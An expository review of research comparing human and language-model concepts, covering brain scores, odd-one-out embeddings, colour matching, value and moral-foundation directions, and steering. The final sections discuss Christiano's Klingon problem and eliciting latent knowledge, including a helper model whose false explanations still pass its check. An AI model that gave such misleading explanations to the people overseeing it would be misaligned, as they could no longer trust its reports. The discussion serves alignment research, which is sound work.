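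Most comparisons between brain activity and language models use a "brain score". Researchers give the same material to a person and a model, fit a linear map from the model's activity to the person's brain activity, and measure how well the map's predictions correlate with the recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this approach. Several found that larger models score higher. But in one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. Larger models may score higher partly because their vectors are longer, which gives the linear map more numbers to work with.

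The match extends beyond reading and listening to vision. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report that the brain's high-level representations of what people see resemble those of language models. However, a good match may depend on only a small part of a model. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each vision network to the fewer than 10 dimensions it shared most widely with other networks, and the networks' similarity to the brain changed little. A network could therefore lack many of the finer distinctions people make and still match the brain well.

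In a study described by López-Cardona and colleagues, Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models on moral reasoning data or on brain recordings from a moral judgement task. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' match to the brain or their performance on the task.

Brain recordings also tend to come from very few people. In *Representation via Multimodal Neural Embeddings*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined electrical recordings from ten people, magnetic recordings from four and fMRI scans from three, all made while people looked at photographs of objects. Their system learns to place each recording near the vector for the same photograph in CLIP, a model of images and text. This helps to identify what someone was looking at, but the agreement between the recordings and CLIP is weak evidence that people and CLIP organise objects alike, because training created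 part of it.

### Text

Text is much easier to collect, and people have written an enormous amount of it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not those that do. This gap may matter less for abstract concepts like fairness than for sensory ones like the smell of coffee.

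The bigger problem with using human writing to judge a language model is that the model also learned from text. If its concept of fairness matched one built from human writing, the match might show only that both came from similar text. People's writing about fairness can also differ from how they judge an actual case.

### Turning choices into vectors

The alternative is to ask people directly. They can rate how similar two things are, say from 0 to 7, but one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. The number of pairs to rate also grows quickly, from 4,278 for 93 colours to 1.7 million for 1,854 objects.

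In the odd-one-out task, participants see three objects and choose the one least like the other two, without using a rating scale. The largest collection of these choices uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The collection contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people but covers only about 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers need to predict the rest with a model of how people choose.

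The usual model gives each object $i$ a vector $x_i$ and treats the dot product of two vectors as the similarity of the objects. The more similar objects $i$ and $j$ are, the more likely people are to choose the third object, $k$:

$$P(k\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}} .$$

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle". A dog is at (2, 0), a horse-drawn cart at (1, 1) and a canoe at (0, 2). The cart has a dot product of 2 with each of the others, while the dog and the canoe have a dot product of 0. The model predicts that 47 per cent of people will choose the canoe as the odd one out, 47 per cent the dog and 6 per cent the cart.

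In practice nobody knows the vectors in advance. Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) starts with 100 random numbers per object and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{choices}}\log P(\text{the choice people made})+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert_1 ,$$

without letting any number fall below zero. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second adds up all the numbers, which pushes most of them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Dot products alone would leave the axes arbitrary, because a rotation doesn't change them. But a rotation usually makes some numbers negative or spreads each object over more dimensions, so the two restrictions favour particular axes that people can try to name.

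In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) named the dimensions they found in models by looking at the 12 objects with the highest values on each dimension. Ten of them described what the objects had in common in one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a label. For the human dimensions, they used names from an earlier study. The names listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "valuable or precious" and "repetitive or spiky". These names are interpretations based only on each dimension's strongest examples.

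*Core dimensions of human material perception* extended the method from objects to materials, deriving 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs.

### Comparing people and models on objects

Du and colleagues collected the same number of odd-one-out choices from two models. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They then fitted an embedding to each model's choices, as earlier researchers had done with people's choices. The ceiling in the table is the best accuracy possible given how inconsistent the choices were.

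| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance: 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions, out of 66, that closely matched a human one (correlation above 0.4) | 31 | 42 | – |

All three embeddings have 66 dimensions because the team kept 66 for each model to match the human number. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for all three. The matches between particular dimensions are better evidence of similarity than the shared total, because the fitting didn't require them.

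The dimensions that didn't match include cases of splitting and merging. People had one dimension for things related to fluids, while Gemini had one for fluids and another for containers. People had separate dimensions for animals and for disgusting things, which Gemini partly combined in a dimension for insects. Neither model had dimensions for red or black, so GPT-3.5 sometimes grouped objects by use where people grouped them by colour. The models could still represent colour without using it to judge similarity.

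Both models are several generations old. A more serious limitation is that an embedding of a model's answers may differ from the space inside the model, where a concept direction would be. Du and colleagues could compare the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model, using 48 objects. The similarities between objects in its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, but those in its internal image vectors correlated at only 0.42 with people's and 0.38 with the model's own answers. The vectors came from the last layer of the image-processing part, so other layers might have agreed better. Even so, human-like answers don't guarantee that a map from a model's internal space to the human one will work.

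Studdiford and colleagues also used answers to compare 77 models with people, because nobody has a general way to find the layer that holds human-like knowledge in every kind of model. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than other models did, while the number of parameters made little difference. Some of that advantage could come from answering the question better, without any change in the underlying concepts.

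Overall scores also hide differences between concepts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tested vision models on separate human dimensions and found that their ranking changed from one dimension to another. Models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did worst on an animal-related dimension, while models trained on images with text did well on it.

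### Making vision models more like people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used human choices to change models. They first fitted an affine map that made a large vision model's similarities predict the THINGS choices, including how uncertain people were. They then used this "teacher" model to label 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs, far more than people could practically have judged, and trained other vision models to reproduce the labels.

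To test the result, they collected new human choices of three kinds. Some triplets contained objects from very different categories, some contained three things from one category, and some contained two things from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores across models, as the percentage of choices that agreed with the majority of people:

| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
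|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| One category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were for very different categories. A model can score above the rate at which people agree with one another because it can learn to predict the majority answer, while individuals often give a different one. The models also became uncertain about more of the cases that people were uncertain about. For very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

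The new arrangement also helped with other tasks. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests in which the models learned each image category from a single example. Before the further training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. The training moved the lizards closer to other animals.

This is a drawback for anyone trying to find out what a model's concepts already are, because the training has changed them.

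### Matching colours without labels

In all these comparisons, researchers knew which object was which. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) compared 93 colours without that information. They averaged similarity ratings of colour pairs from 426 people with typical colour vision and, separately, from 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their web colour codes.

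The team then used Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which compares only the distances within each set, and kept the best-fitting of 500 attempts. They used the colour labels only to check the match. For comparison, they included distances in RGB (a colour's amounts of red, green and blue) and in LAB (a standard formula for how different two colours look).

| Sets compared | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly (chance: 1.1%) |
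|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Typical vision and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour blindness and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.1% |
| Colour blindness and typical vision | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation was only slightly lower than GPT-4's, but almost none of LAB's colours matched. Two sets can correlate highly because they agree about broad groups, such as reds and blues, even if they disagree about individual shades. GPT-3.5's mistakes were less severe than LAB's because it tended to match a colour with a similar one.

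GPT-4's colours matched those of people with typical colour vision almost perfectly, but matched those of people with atypical colour vision no better than chance. A model's concept of fairness could likewise match one group's and not another's, and a researcher with data only from the first group would not discover the mismatch.

Kawakita and colleagues point out that the participants, and probably most of GPT-4's training text, came from English-speaking backgrounds, which may have made the match easier. They also couldn't inspect GPT-4's internal vectors. GPT-4 may have learned to predict how people rate colours without organising colours that way internally.

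### When the best fit is the wrong model

A flexible map can hide the differences that researchers want to find. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models. They fitted a linear map to predict the THINGS choices from one model's vectors, then used it to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as people's. Next, they fitted all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch and recorded which one best predicted new choices. The model that generated the choices should have predicted them best.

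The model that had generated the choices ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and still less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had generated the choices.

Avitan and Golan always tested the models on images left out of the fitting, which exposes a map that has merely memorised its pairs, but this didn't solve the problem. The linear map still moved every model's arrangement towards the human one, making the models harder to tell apart. Models whose arrangement had to change most were especially hard to identify. With less flexible maps, the right model was easier to identify, but the models predicted people's choices less accurately.

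The problem is worse with real people, because none of the candidate models is the process that generates their choices. With a flexible map, a model could predict people's judgements about fairness very well even if it arranged the relevant concepts quite differently than people do. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test items on which the candidate models disagree. For values, these might be cases where equality and proportionality conflict.

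### Context and disagreement

An embedding gives each concept one position, but people's sense of similarity changes with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) studied choices that people had made among three objects while looking at an additional picture. In one example, the objects were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the additional picture showed a deer. People chose the canoe, while a model that ignored the deer chose the dog.

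The team replaced the ordinary dot product with

$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top A_c\,x_j ,$$

where the matrix $A_c$ depends on the context $c$ and changes how much each direction counts. In the earlier example with two numbers per object, suppose the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves the weight of "vehicle". The similarity of the dog and the cart rises from 2 to 4, and that of the cart and the canoe falls from 2 to 1. The predicted share of people who choose the canoe goes up from 47 to 94 per cent.

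Allowing for context improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent, and it helped even the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already adjusted to human choices. In ordinary odd-one-out data, the third object provides some context, but the embedding averages over a huge number of random third objects. This could blur value concepts badly. "Fair" may be close to "earned" when people discuss wages and close to "equal" when they divide a cake among children, but an embedding that gives it a single position would place it somewhere between the two.

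Human similarity judgments can also depend on direction. People may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A, which an ordinary distance cannot reproduce because it is the same both ways. Born and colleagues note that this was one reason the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance.

People also disagree with one another. Avitan and Golan report that different participants who judge the same THINGS triplet agree only about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for random choices. Most triplets went to only one person, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising choice was a careless mistake or a real difference in how that person sees things. The resulting space pools the judgments of mostly English-speaking internet users and may not describe any one of them. This is a particular problem for concepts people disagree about, such as fairness.

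### From objects to values

Nearly all this evidence concerns objects and colours. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their comparison with 213 emotion words. Emotions are closer to values, but they are not judgements about what anyone ought to do. Even dimensions that sound like values, such as "valuable or precious", come from people comparing photographs of objects.

Collecting enough choices about value words would be fairly easy. Studdiford and colleagues estimate that embedding $n$ concepts in $d$ dimensions takes at least about $n\,d\log_2 n$ choices. For 100 value words in 20 dimensions, that is about 13,300 choices, far fewer than in THINGS.

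Making the choices measure the right thing would be harder. People might call justice and mercy similar because both concern punishment, even though the two often lead to opposite decisions. Showing people three cases instead of three words would bring the task closer to actual judgement, but they might group the cases by setting, such as office or family. Researchers could tell them to consider only how wrong each action is, but that would decide in advance which dimension matters. Value questionnaires and moral labels for particular cases also decide this in advance, though they at least record people's direct answers about right and wrong.

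## Have human counterparts of models' value concepts been found?

Researchers have found directions for fairness, benevolence, power and other human values in dozens of language models. Each time, they chose a human value first and then looked for it in the model. To find the human counterpart of a model's own value concept, they would have to start with a concept in the model, map it into a space of human concepts and identify it there, which none of these studies has done.

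### Early proposals

The 2022 project *Translating between Latent Spaces* came closest to a plan for finding such counterparts. Working with a toy world of moving circles, its members proposed generating sequences of observations with the first model, recording the second model's state for each one, and labelling that state with the first model's concept. A decision tree or a small network could then learn to read the concept from the second model's state. This method learns from matched examples, but only for one concept at a time.

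Their experiment with real networks, the search for shoe height, was more modest. They got the direction by adding two white pixels to the top of a shoe in a picture and subtracting the original picture's vector from the edited picture's. To stop the direction from also changing brightness in the larger network, they tried to keep only the part at right angles to a brightness direction. This failed because the brightness direction depended on how they had brightened the shoe, and following it could also make the shoe taller.

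The project didn't test any value concepts. Height and brightness were both human concepts, and the members expected such concepts to have equivalents in the networks. They didn't expect the reverse to hold for every network concept. For example, one network, which described each picture with only two numbers, had a region for things halfway between a T-shirt and trousers. The members also expected the networks to miss "global" concepts, such as how formal a piece of clothing is. Fairness is more like formality than like shoe height.

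After vec2vec succeeded in 2025, some readers discussing it online proposed more ambitious uses: applying it to models' internal activity, or translating between a model's space and one that reflects human language. One reader suggested looking for concepts that model A has and model B lacks by sending a vector from A on two round trips, one to the shared space and one through B, and checking what is lost only on the trip through B. This would miss some mistakes, because a vector can pass through the wrong concept and still return correctly. Another reader doubted that the translations depended only on meaning, since an embedding may also record how often particular words occur in a text. Nobody in the discussion reported trying any of this on values.

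### Schwartz's circle of values

Several later studies used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic human values and arranged them in a circle. Nine of them fall into four broad groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism (everyone's welfare), benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security |
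| Self-enhancement | power, achievement |
| Openness to change | stimulation, self-direction |

The tenth, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. The groups appear around the circle in the same order as in the table. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who give one high priority tend to do the same for the other. Values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict.

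In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle inside language models. From real users' questions to chatbots, they collected 26,334 that bore on the ten values. Each model answered them once without special instructions and once when told to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then marked which answers expressed the value. The team applied difference in means to each set of answers to get an unprompted and a prompted direction for every value. The two directions for a value overlapped, so the team also extracted a shared axis, roughly their average.

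In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten shared axes. If the axes were at right angles to one another, as random directions in such a large space nearly are, two dimensions would account for only 22 per cent. The ten axes therefore lie fairly close to a plane, but they could do so without forming Schwartz's circle.

To test for the circle, Han and colleagues used a Procrustes fit that could also rescale the points. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the fit explained, for the shared axes and for random directions:

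| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random | Ten values | Ten values, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores for the four groups look high, but four points are easy to fit. On a plane they have eight coordinates, and the fit can adjust four numbers: two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale. It can also reflect the points. Suppose we scatter $n$ points at random, drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution, and fit them to evenly spaced points on a circle. The average score is then

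$$\mathbb E[R^2]=\frac{3}{2(n-1)},$$

which is 0.5 for four points and 0.17 for ten. Han and colleagues got similar scores when they shuffled the value labels: 0.46 to 0.56 for the four groups and about 0.17 for the ten values.

Random directions contain no more information about values than shuffled labels do, yet they scored 0.23 to 0.25 on the ten values. Part of the procedure may have raised these scores, so random directions are a safer comparison than shuffled labels. Compared with random directions, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly matches the circle of ten values. The other two models scored less than 0.01 higher than random directions, well within the margin of error. On the four groups, all three models scored higher than random directions, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, though only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are some evidence that models arrange the broad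 groups as Schwartz's theory predicts, but very little evidence that they order all ten values correctly.

The fit also relied on the labels, because the team specified which axis belonged to which value. Ten evenly spaced points on a circle can be matched to themselves in twenty ways by rotation and reflection. A method that compares only distances would score all twenty equally. One of the nineteen wrong matchings is a half-turn, which pairs every value with its opposite.

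The evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. Adding an unprompted direction raised a model's score for that value on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and adding a prompted one raised it by 2.44. Directions found using English answers also worked on the questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In text-based games, steering with "power" increased power-seeking, and steering with "benevolence" reduced it.

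It is less clear what concept each direction represents. The prompted direction differed from the unprompted one in a similar way for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 between the differences. Han and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to follow instructions. If so, a direction found by telling a model to value security partly represents following instructions.

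The team also looked for individual neurons that contribute to the shared axes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three neurons are listed for power and conformity. According to GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, one responds to safety and approval, one to criticism and displeasure, and one to words for recurring intervals, such as "daily" and "monthly". Each value's whole direction may be more specific than these neurons, but a researcher who saw only the neurons would struggle to say which value they belonged to.

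### Moral foundations

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) covered more languages in an earlier study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They looked for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three families of models. They found a direction for each concept from pairs of contrasting texts, then checked whether it ranked new pairs correctly, which guessing would do half the time. Averaged over the seven concepts, the directions in even the smallest model ranked at least 65 per cent of pairs correctly in every language in its training data. Those in a larger model from the same family exceeded 81 per cent in ten of its twelve languages.

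The directions for a concept were not always similar across languages, particularly between languages with a lot of training text and languages with little. In Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, the English directions were quite different from the others. One model may therefore have several versions of a value concept, and a map fitted on English text might translate only one of them.

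Xu and colleagues took their examples of fairness from a collection of sentences about social stereotypes. Other researchers use moral foundations theory, in which the opposite of fairness is cheating. Two directions labeled "fairness" may therefore represent different concepts.

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, explains moral judgement in terms of a few basic concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while the other three bind groups together.

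*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched 14 models for directions that represent the five usual moral foundations. It found the directions by difference in means, using about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation and scenarios in which someone merely breaks a social convention. It then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

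Seven of the models were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. In all seven, each of the five directions distinguished the relevant posts from the comparison texts at its best layer. In the weakest cases, a relevant post scored higher than a comparison text only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and choosing the best layer somewhat inflates even that figure. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a foundation scored lower than the comparison texts in a third of the layers on average.

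Still, these results suggest that models pick up moral distinctions from ordinary text. Training the models as assistants then changed the directions, making care easier to distinguish in Llama-3.1-8B but all five foundations harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5-7B. A match found in a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant built from it.

Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral concepts as isomorphic to human judgement. But isomorphism requires reproducing the relations between care and the other foundations, which is much harder than distinguishing posts about care from other texts.

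Steering gave more consistent results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the foundation's direction raised the model's score on a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion. The questionnaire asks about equality and proportionality separately, but the team averaged the two into a single fairness score, so the test can't show whether the fairness direction represents equality, proportionality, or a mix of both.

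Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined how the moral foundations relate to one another. He trained a linear classifier for each of six foundations, including liberty, on three small models, using pairs of otherwise similar sentences, one moral and one neutral. He then took each classifier's weights as the direction for that foundation.

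In the main model, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions for six non-moral concepts, such as verb tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional intensity rather than morality, since the study had no control for intensity.

The average similarity of the non-moral concepts rose from 0.013 to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson compared them all with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of giving each concept its own matched set. Two value directions can therefore look alike just because researchers used the same comparison texts for both.

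The models did not divide the foundations into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups. They most often grouped care, which protects individuals, with sanctity, which binds groups. But the statistical test had almost no power, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth out of ten, which counts against the theory's account of these models but doesn't rule it out.

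### Where human schemes fit models badly

Other studies give more reason to doubt that models organise values as people do. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, also searched for Schwartz's ten values. In their first attempt, many of the texts GPT-4o wrote about security concerned finance or the internet, so a classifier trained on them partly learned to recognise those topics. They fixed this by asking for an opposite version of each text with the same setting and sentence structure. The two sets of texts then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

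The correction may have been incomplete. To see what the new security direction stood for, the team checked which words it made most likely in Llama-3-8B. These included "security" and "diligence", but also "installing".

In Llama-2-7B, values from the same Schwartz group tended to have similar directions. But security and self-direction also had similar directions, even though they conflict in Schwartz's theory. Jin and colleagues conclude that models don't replicate the human value system and that some of their understanding of values conflicts with ours.

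A less worrying explanation is that distance means different things in the two spaces. Two values are far apart on Schwartz's circle if people who prioritise one tend not to prioritise the other, whereas two directions in a model are far apart if texts expressing the values produce different activity. A text about saving money to be safe and one about saving money to be independent express opposing priorities but have a lot in common, so the model could represent both values much as people do and still place them close together. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the model's directions with people's judgements of how similar the values are, instead of with how people rank them.

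Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid starting with a human value scheme. They extracted value words from text that models had written, then used other language models to measure how strongly 33 models expressed each value. Each model answered under 21 prompts, which gave 693 sets of measurements. The team grouped values that rose and fell together across those sets into five factors, which they named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

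Rationality, which includes objectivity and logic, has no obvious equivalent among Schwartz's ten values. The social responsibility factor combines equity, equality, empathy and teamwork, though people often treat some of these as competing ideas of fairness.

The team compared how well its factors and Schwartz's values accounted for the measurements:

| Scheme | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) | Accuracy in predicting which of two models is safer |
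|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |

The five factors have a better comparative fit index (CFI), but Schwartz's scheme has a slightly better root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). None of the schemes fits well, because none reaches the CFI of 0.90 that statisticians usually look for. The comparison also gave the five factors an advantage, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same measurements. For Schwartz's scheme, they used an embedding model to assign their own value words to his categories. This is reasonable evidence that Schwartz's ten values describe these models poorly, but weaker evidence that the five factors describe them well.

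Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, asked which values change together when someone steers a model. They had two small models answer questions about 17 values while playing 100 different characters and while the team strengthened various SAE features. From the answers, they inferred a graph of which values influence which others. GPT-4o drew up a second graph based on Schwartz's theory. The team then tested both graphs on new characters and questions by steering one value and checking whether the predicted values changed:

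| Model and method | Predicted by the model's graph | Not predicted by the model's graph | Predicted by the Schwartz graph | Not predicted by the Schwartz graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, characters | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, characters | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, SAE features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Each number is the average share of cases in which a value changed. Values changed less often when the Schwartz graph predicted they would than when it didn't. The graph inferred from the model's answers did better, but values still changed about half the time when it didn't predict a change. It also had the advantage of being based on the model's own behaviour. A fairer comparison would use a graph inferred from people's answers to the same questions, because GPT-4o's reading of Schwartz may not be a good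 guide to how people's values influence one another.

A model can also have the same value concepts as people but rank them differently. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's ten values to score 106 models and about 95,000 people from an international survey. The two countries furthest apart were separated by a distance of 0.48, and most of the models were further than that from even the closest country. Almost all of the gap came from a difference in average priorities, not from how much the answers varied.

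This shows that models answer questions about values differently from any national population, but it doesn't show that they have different concepts of those values. For example, two people can agree about what power is but disagree about whether to seek it. The method also couldn't have detected an unfamiliar value, because Zhang and colleagues turned every answer into scores on the same ten human values.

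### Starting from the model

Researchers who start with a human category can't easily discover that it is the wrong one. Difference in means produces a direction for any two groups of texts, even ones about gardening and boats. If the direction also sorts new texts correctly, the model represents some difference between the groups, but it may not treat that difference as a single concept.

Suppose a model ranks its options by their score along the direction (1, 1, 4). Researchers look for fairness and find it at (1, 0, 0), then look for loyalty and find it at (0, 1, 0). Steering along either direction changes the model's choices, so both searches appear to succeed. But the part of the model's criterion that fairness and loyalty account for is only

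$$\frac{1^2+1^2}{1^2+1^2+4^2}=0.11 .$$

The rest lies along the third axis, which the researchers never examined because they had no name for it.

Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in moral dilemmas. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain, so care conflicts with authority. He found a direction for each of the 15 conflicts between two foundations. On average, the directions for the two foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of the direction for their conflict, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. He takes most of the remainder to be specific to the conflict, though some of it is probably noise, because he had only 20 pairs of texts for each conflict. Even so, knowing where a model represents care and authority may reveal little about how it represents a choice between them, and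 people's values matter most in such choices.

The opposite approach would be to find a concept in the model without using a human value to select it. SAEs offer one way to do this, because they learn features without human labels. Yu and colleagues used them and found that care broke down into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. However, they examined only the features closest to their directions for the five foundations, so they would have missed any feature that affected the model's moral choices but resembled none of the five.

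Ye and colleagues started with what models wrote, which is closer to the right approach. But they studied outputs rather than internal directions, and they described those outputs in human value words from the start. Their factors also describe how models and prompts differ from one another, so a value that every model held equally strongly would not show up as a factor.

Kang and colleagues came closest, although they weren't looking for counterparts. They chose 25 SAE features in each model because the words "your values" in the prompt strongly activated them, not because they matched any particular human value. They then strengthened one feature at a time and recorded which of the 17 values changed. Strengthening feature 1312 in Gemma, for instance, changed the model's answer about whether it should keep working until everything is perfect. The effects were fairly consistent across new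 characters and questions.

The result describes a model's feature in human terms but does not identify a human counterpart. A single feature changed about four of the 17 values on average, so it usually had no single human value to match. The team also used no data from people and fitted no map, so they could not tell whether the same values would change together in a person.

Schwartz's circle couldn't serve as the missing human space on its own. It has only ten points, while a vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so an unconstrained linear map could almost certainly fit the ten points perfectly even with the wrong labels. The map would also leave the position of an eleventh concept found in the model almost entirely undetermined.

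## How could anyone check that a translated value concept is right?

Suppose researchers found a concept that governs a model's choices, and a map translated it as "fairness". They would still need to check the translation. Someone who speaks both English and Spanish can check a translation between them, but nobody has first-hand knowledge of both a model's concepts and people's.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described this problem using Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*.

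### Translating Klingon

Imagine we have plenty of English text and plenty of Klingon text, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. We train a language model on all of it, and it becomes fluent in both. It has probably learned enough to translate a Klingon sentence into English. But we can't reward it for translating well, because we can't check whether its translations are right.

Christiano wanted the model to explain each term as well as it could, even if the term had no neat equivalent. He also wanted it to admit uncertainty, for example by saying that a word seems to mean a small animal, a bit like a frog.

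He didn't think existing methods would achieve this. The published methods for translating without matched examples gave readers no way to find out how uncertain a translation was or to have a difficult phrase explained. He also saw no reason to think that these methods used everything the model had learned.

Another option was human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. But someone who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better.

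Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, did not solve the problem either. If the models disagreed about whether "qapla" means great success or minor success, the judge would have to weigh weak evidence from many phrases, and the debaters would first have to agree on what the rest of each phrase meant. The models might not even be able to produce the evidence, just as a Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which she learned a word.

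Christiano's tentative idea was to train a helper model that explains Klingon phrases. A person reads some Klingon with the helper's explanations and predicts the next word, and training rewards the helper when the prediction is right. The person then uses the helper to judge proposed translations.

A false explanation can still lead to a correct prediction. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the person the word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had already said that the scheme needed a way to favour helpers that really explain, and that he had no credible general method for doing this. He thought a crude preference for helpers that explain what terms mean might be enough for Klingon.

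As an alternative, another commenter proposed that two models each write a whole dictionary and a judge decide which is more useful for a random passage. Christiano replied that repeating this throughout training would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. The commenter also proposed asking the model to complete a sentence about what researchers had concluded a phrase meant. Christiano answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, which might be less than the model knew.

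Another suggestion was to take a Klingon translation of the first half of an English text, have a translator produce the second half, and reward the translator if the model assigned that half a high probability. But a fluent, plausible continuation could get a high probability and still mean something different from the English.

This is hard to test on human languages because, as *Is LLM Translation Without Rosetta Stone Possible* points out, large collections of English and Chinese text contain many bilingual documents. Fu, Liu and colleagues note that models can still translate when their training text excludes sentences paired with their translations, so they must be able to learn from less direct evidence. But the researchers could recognise a good translation, which nobody can do for Klingon.

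### What the model knows and what people would say

A year later, Christiano and others generalised the problem to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

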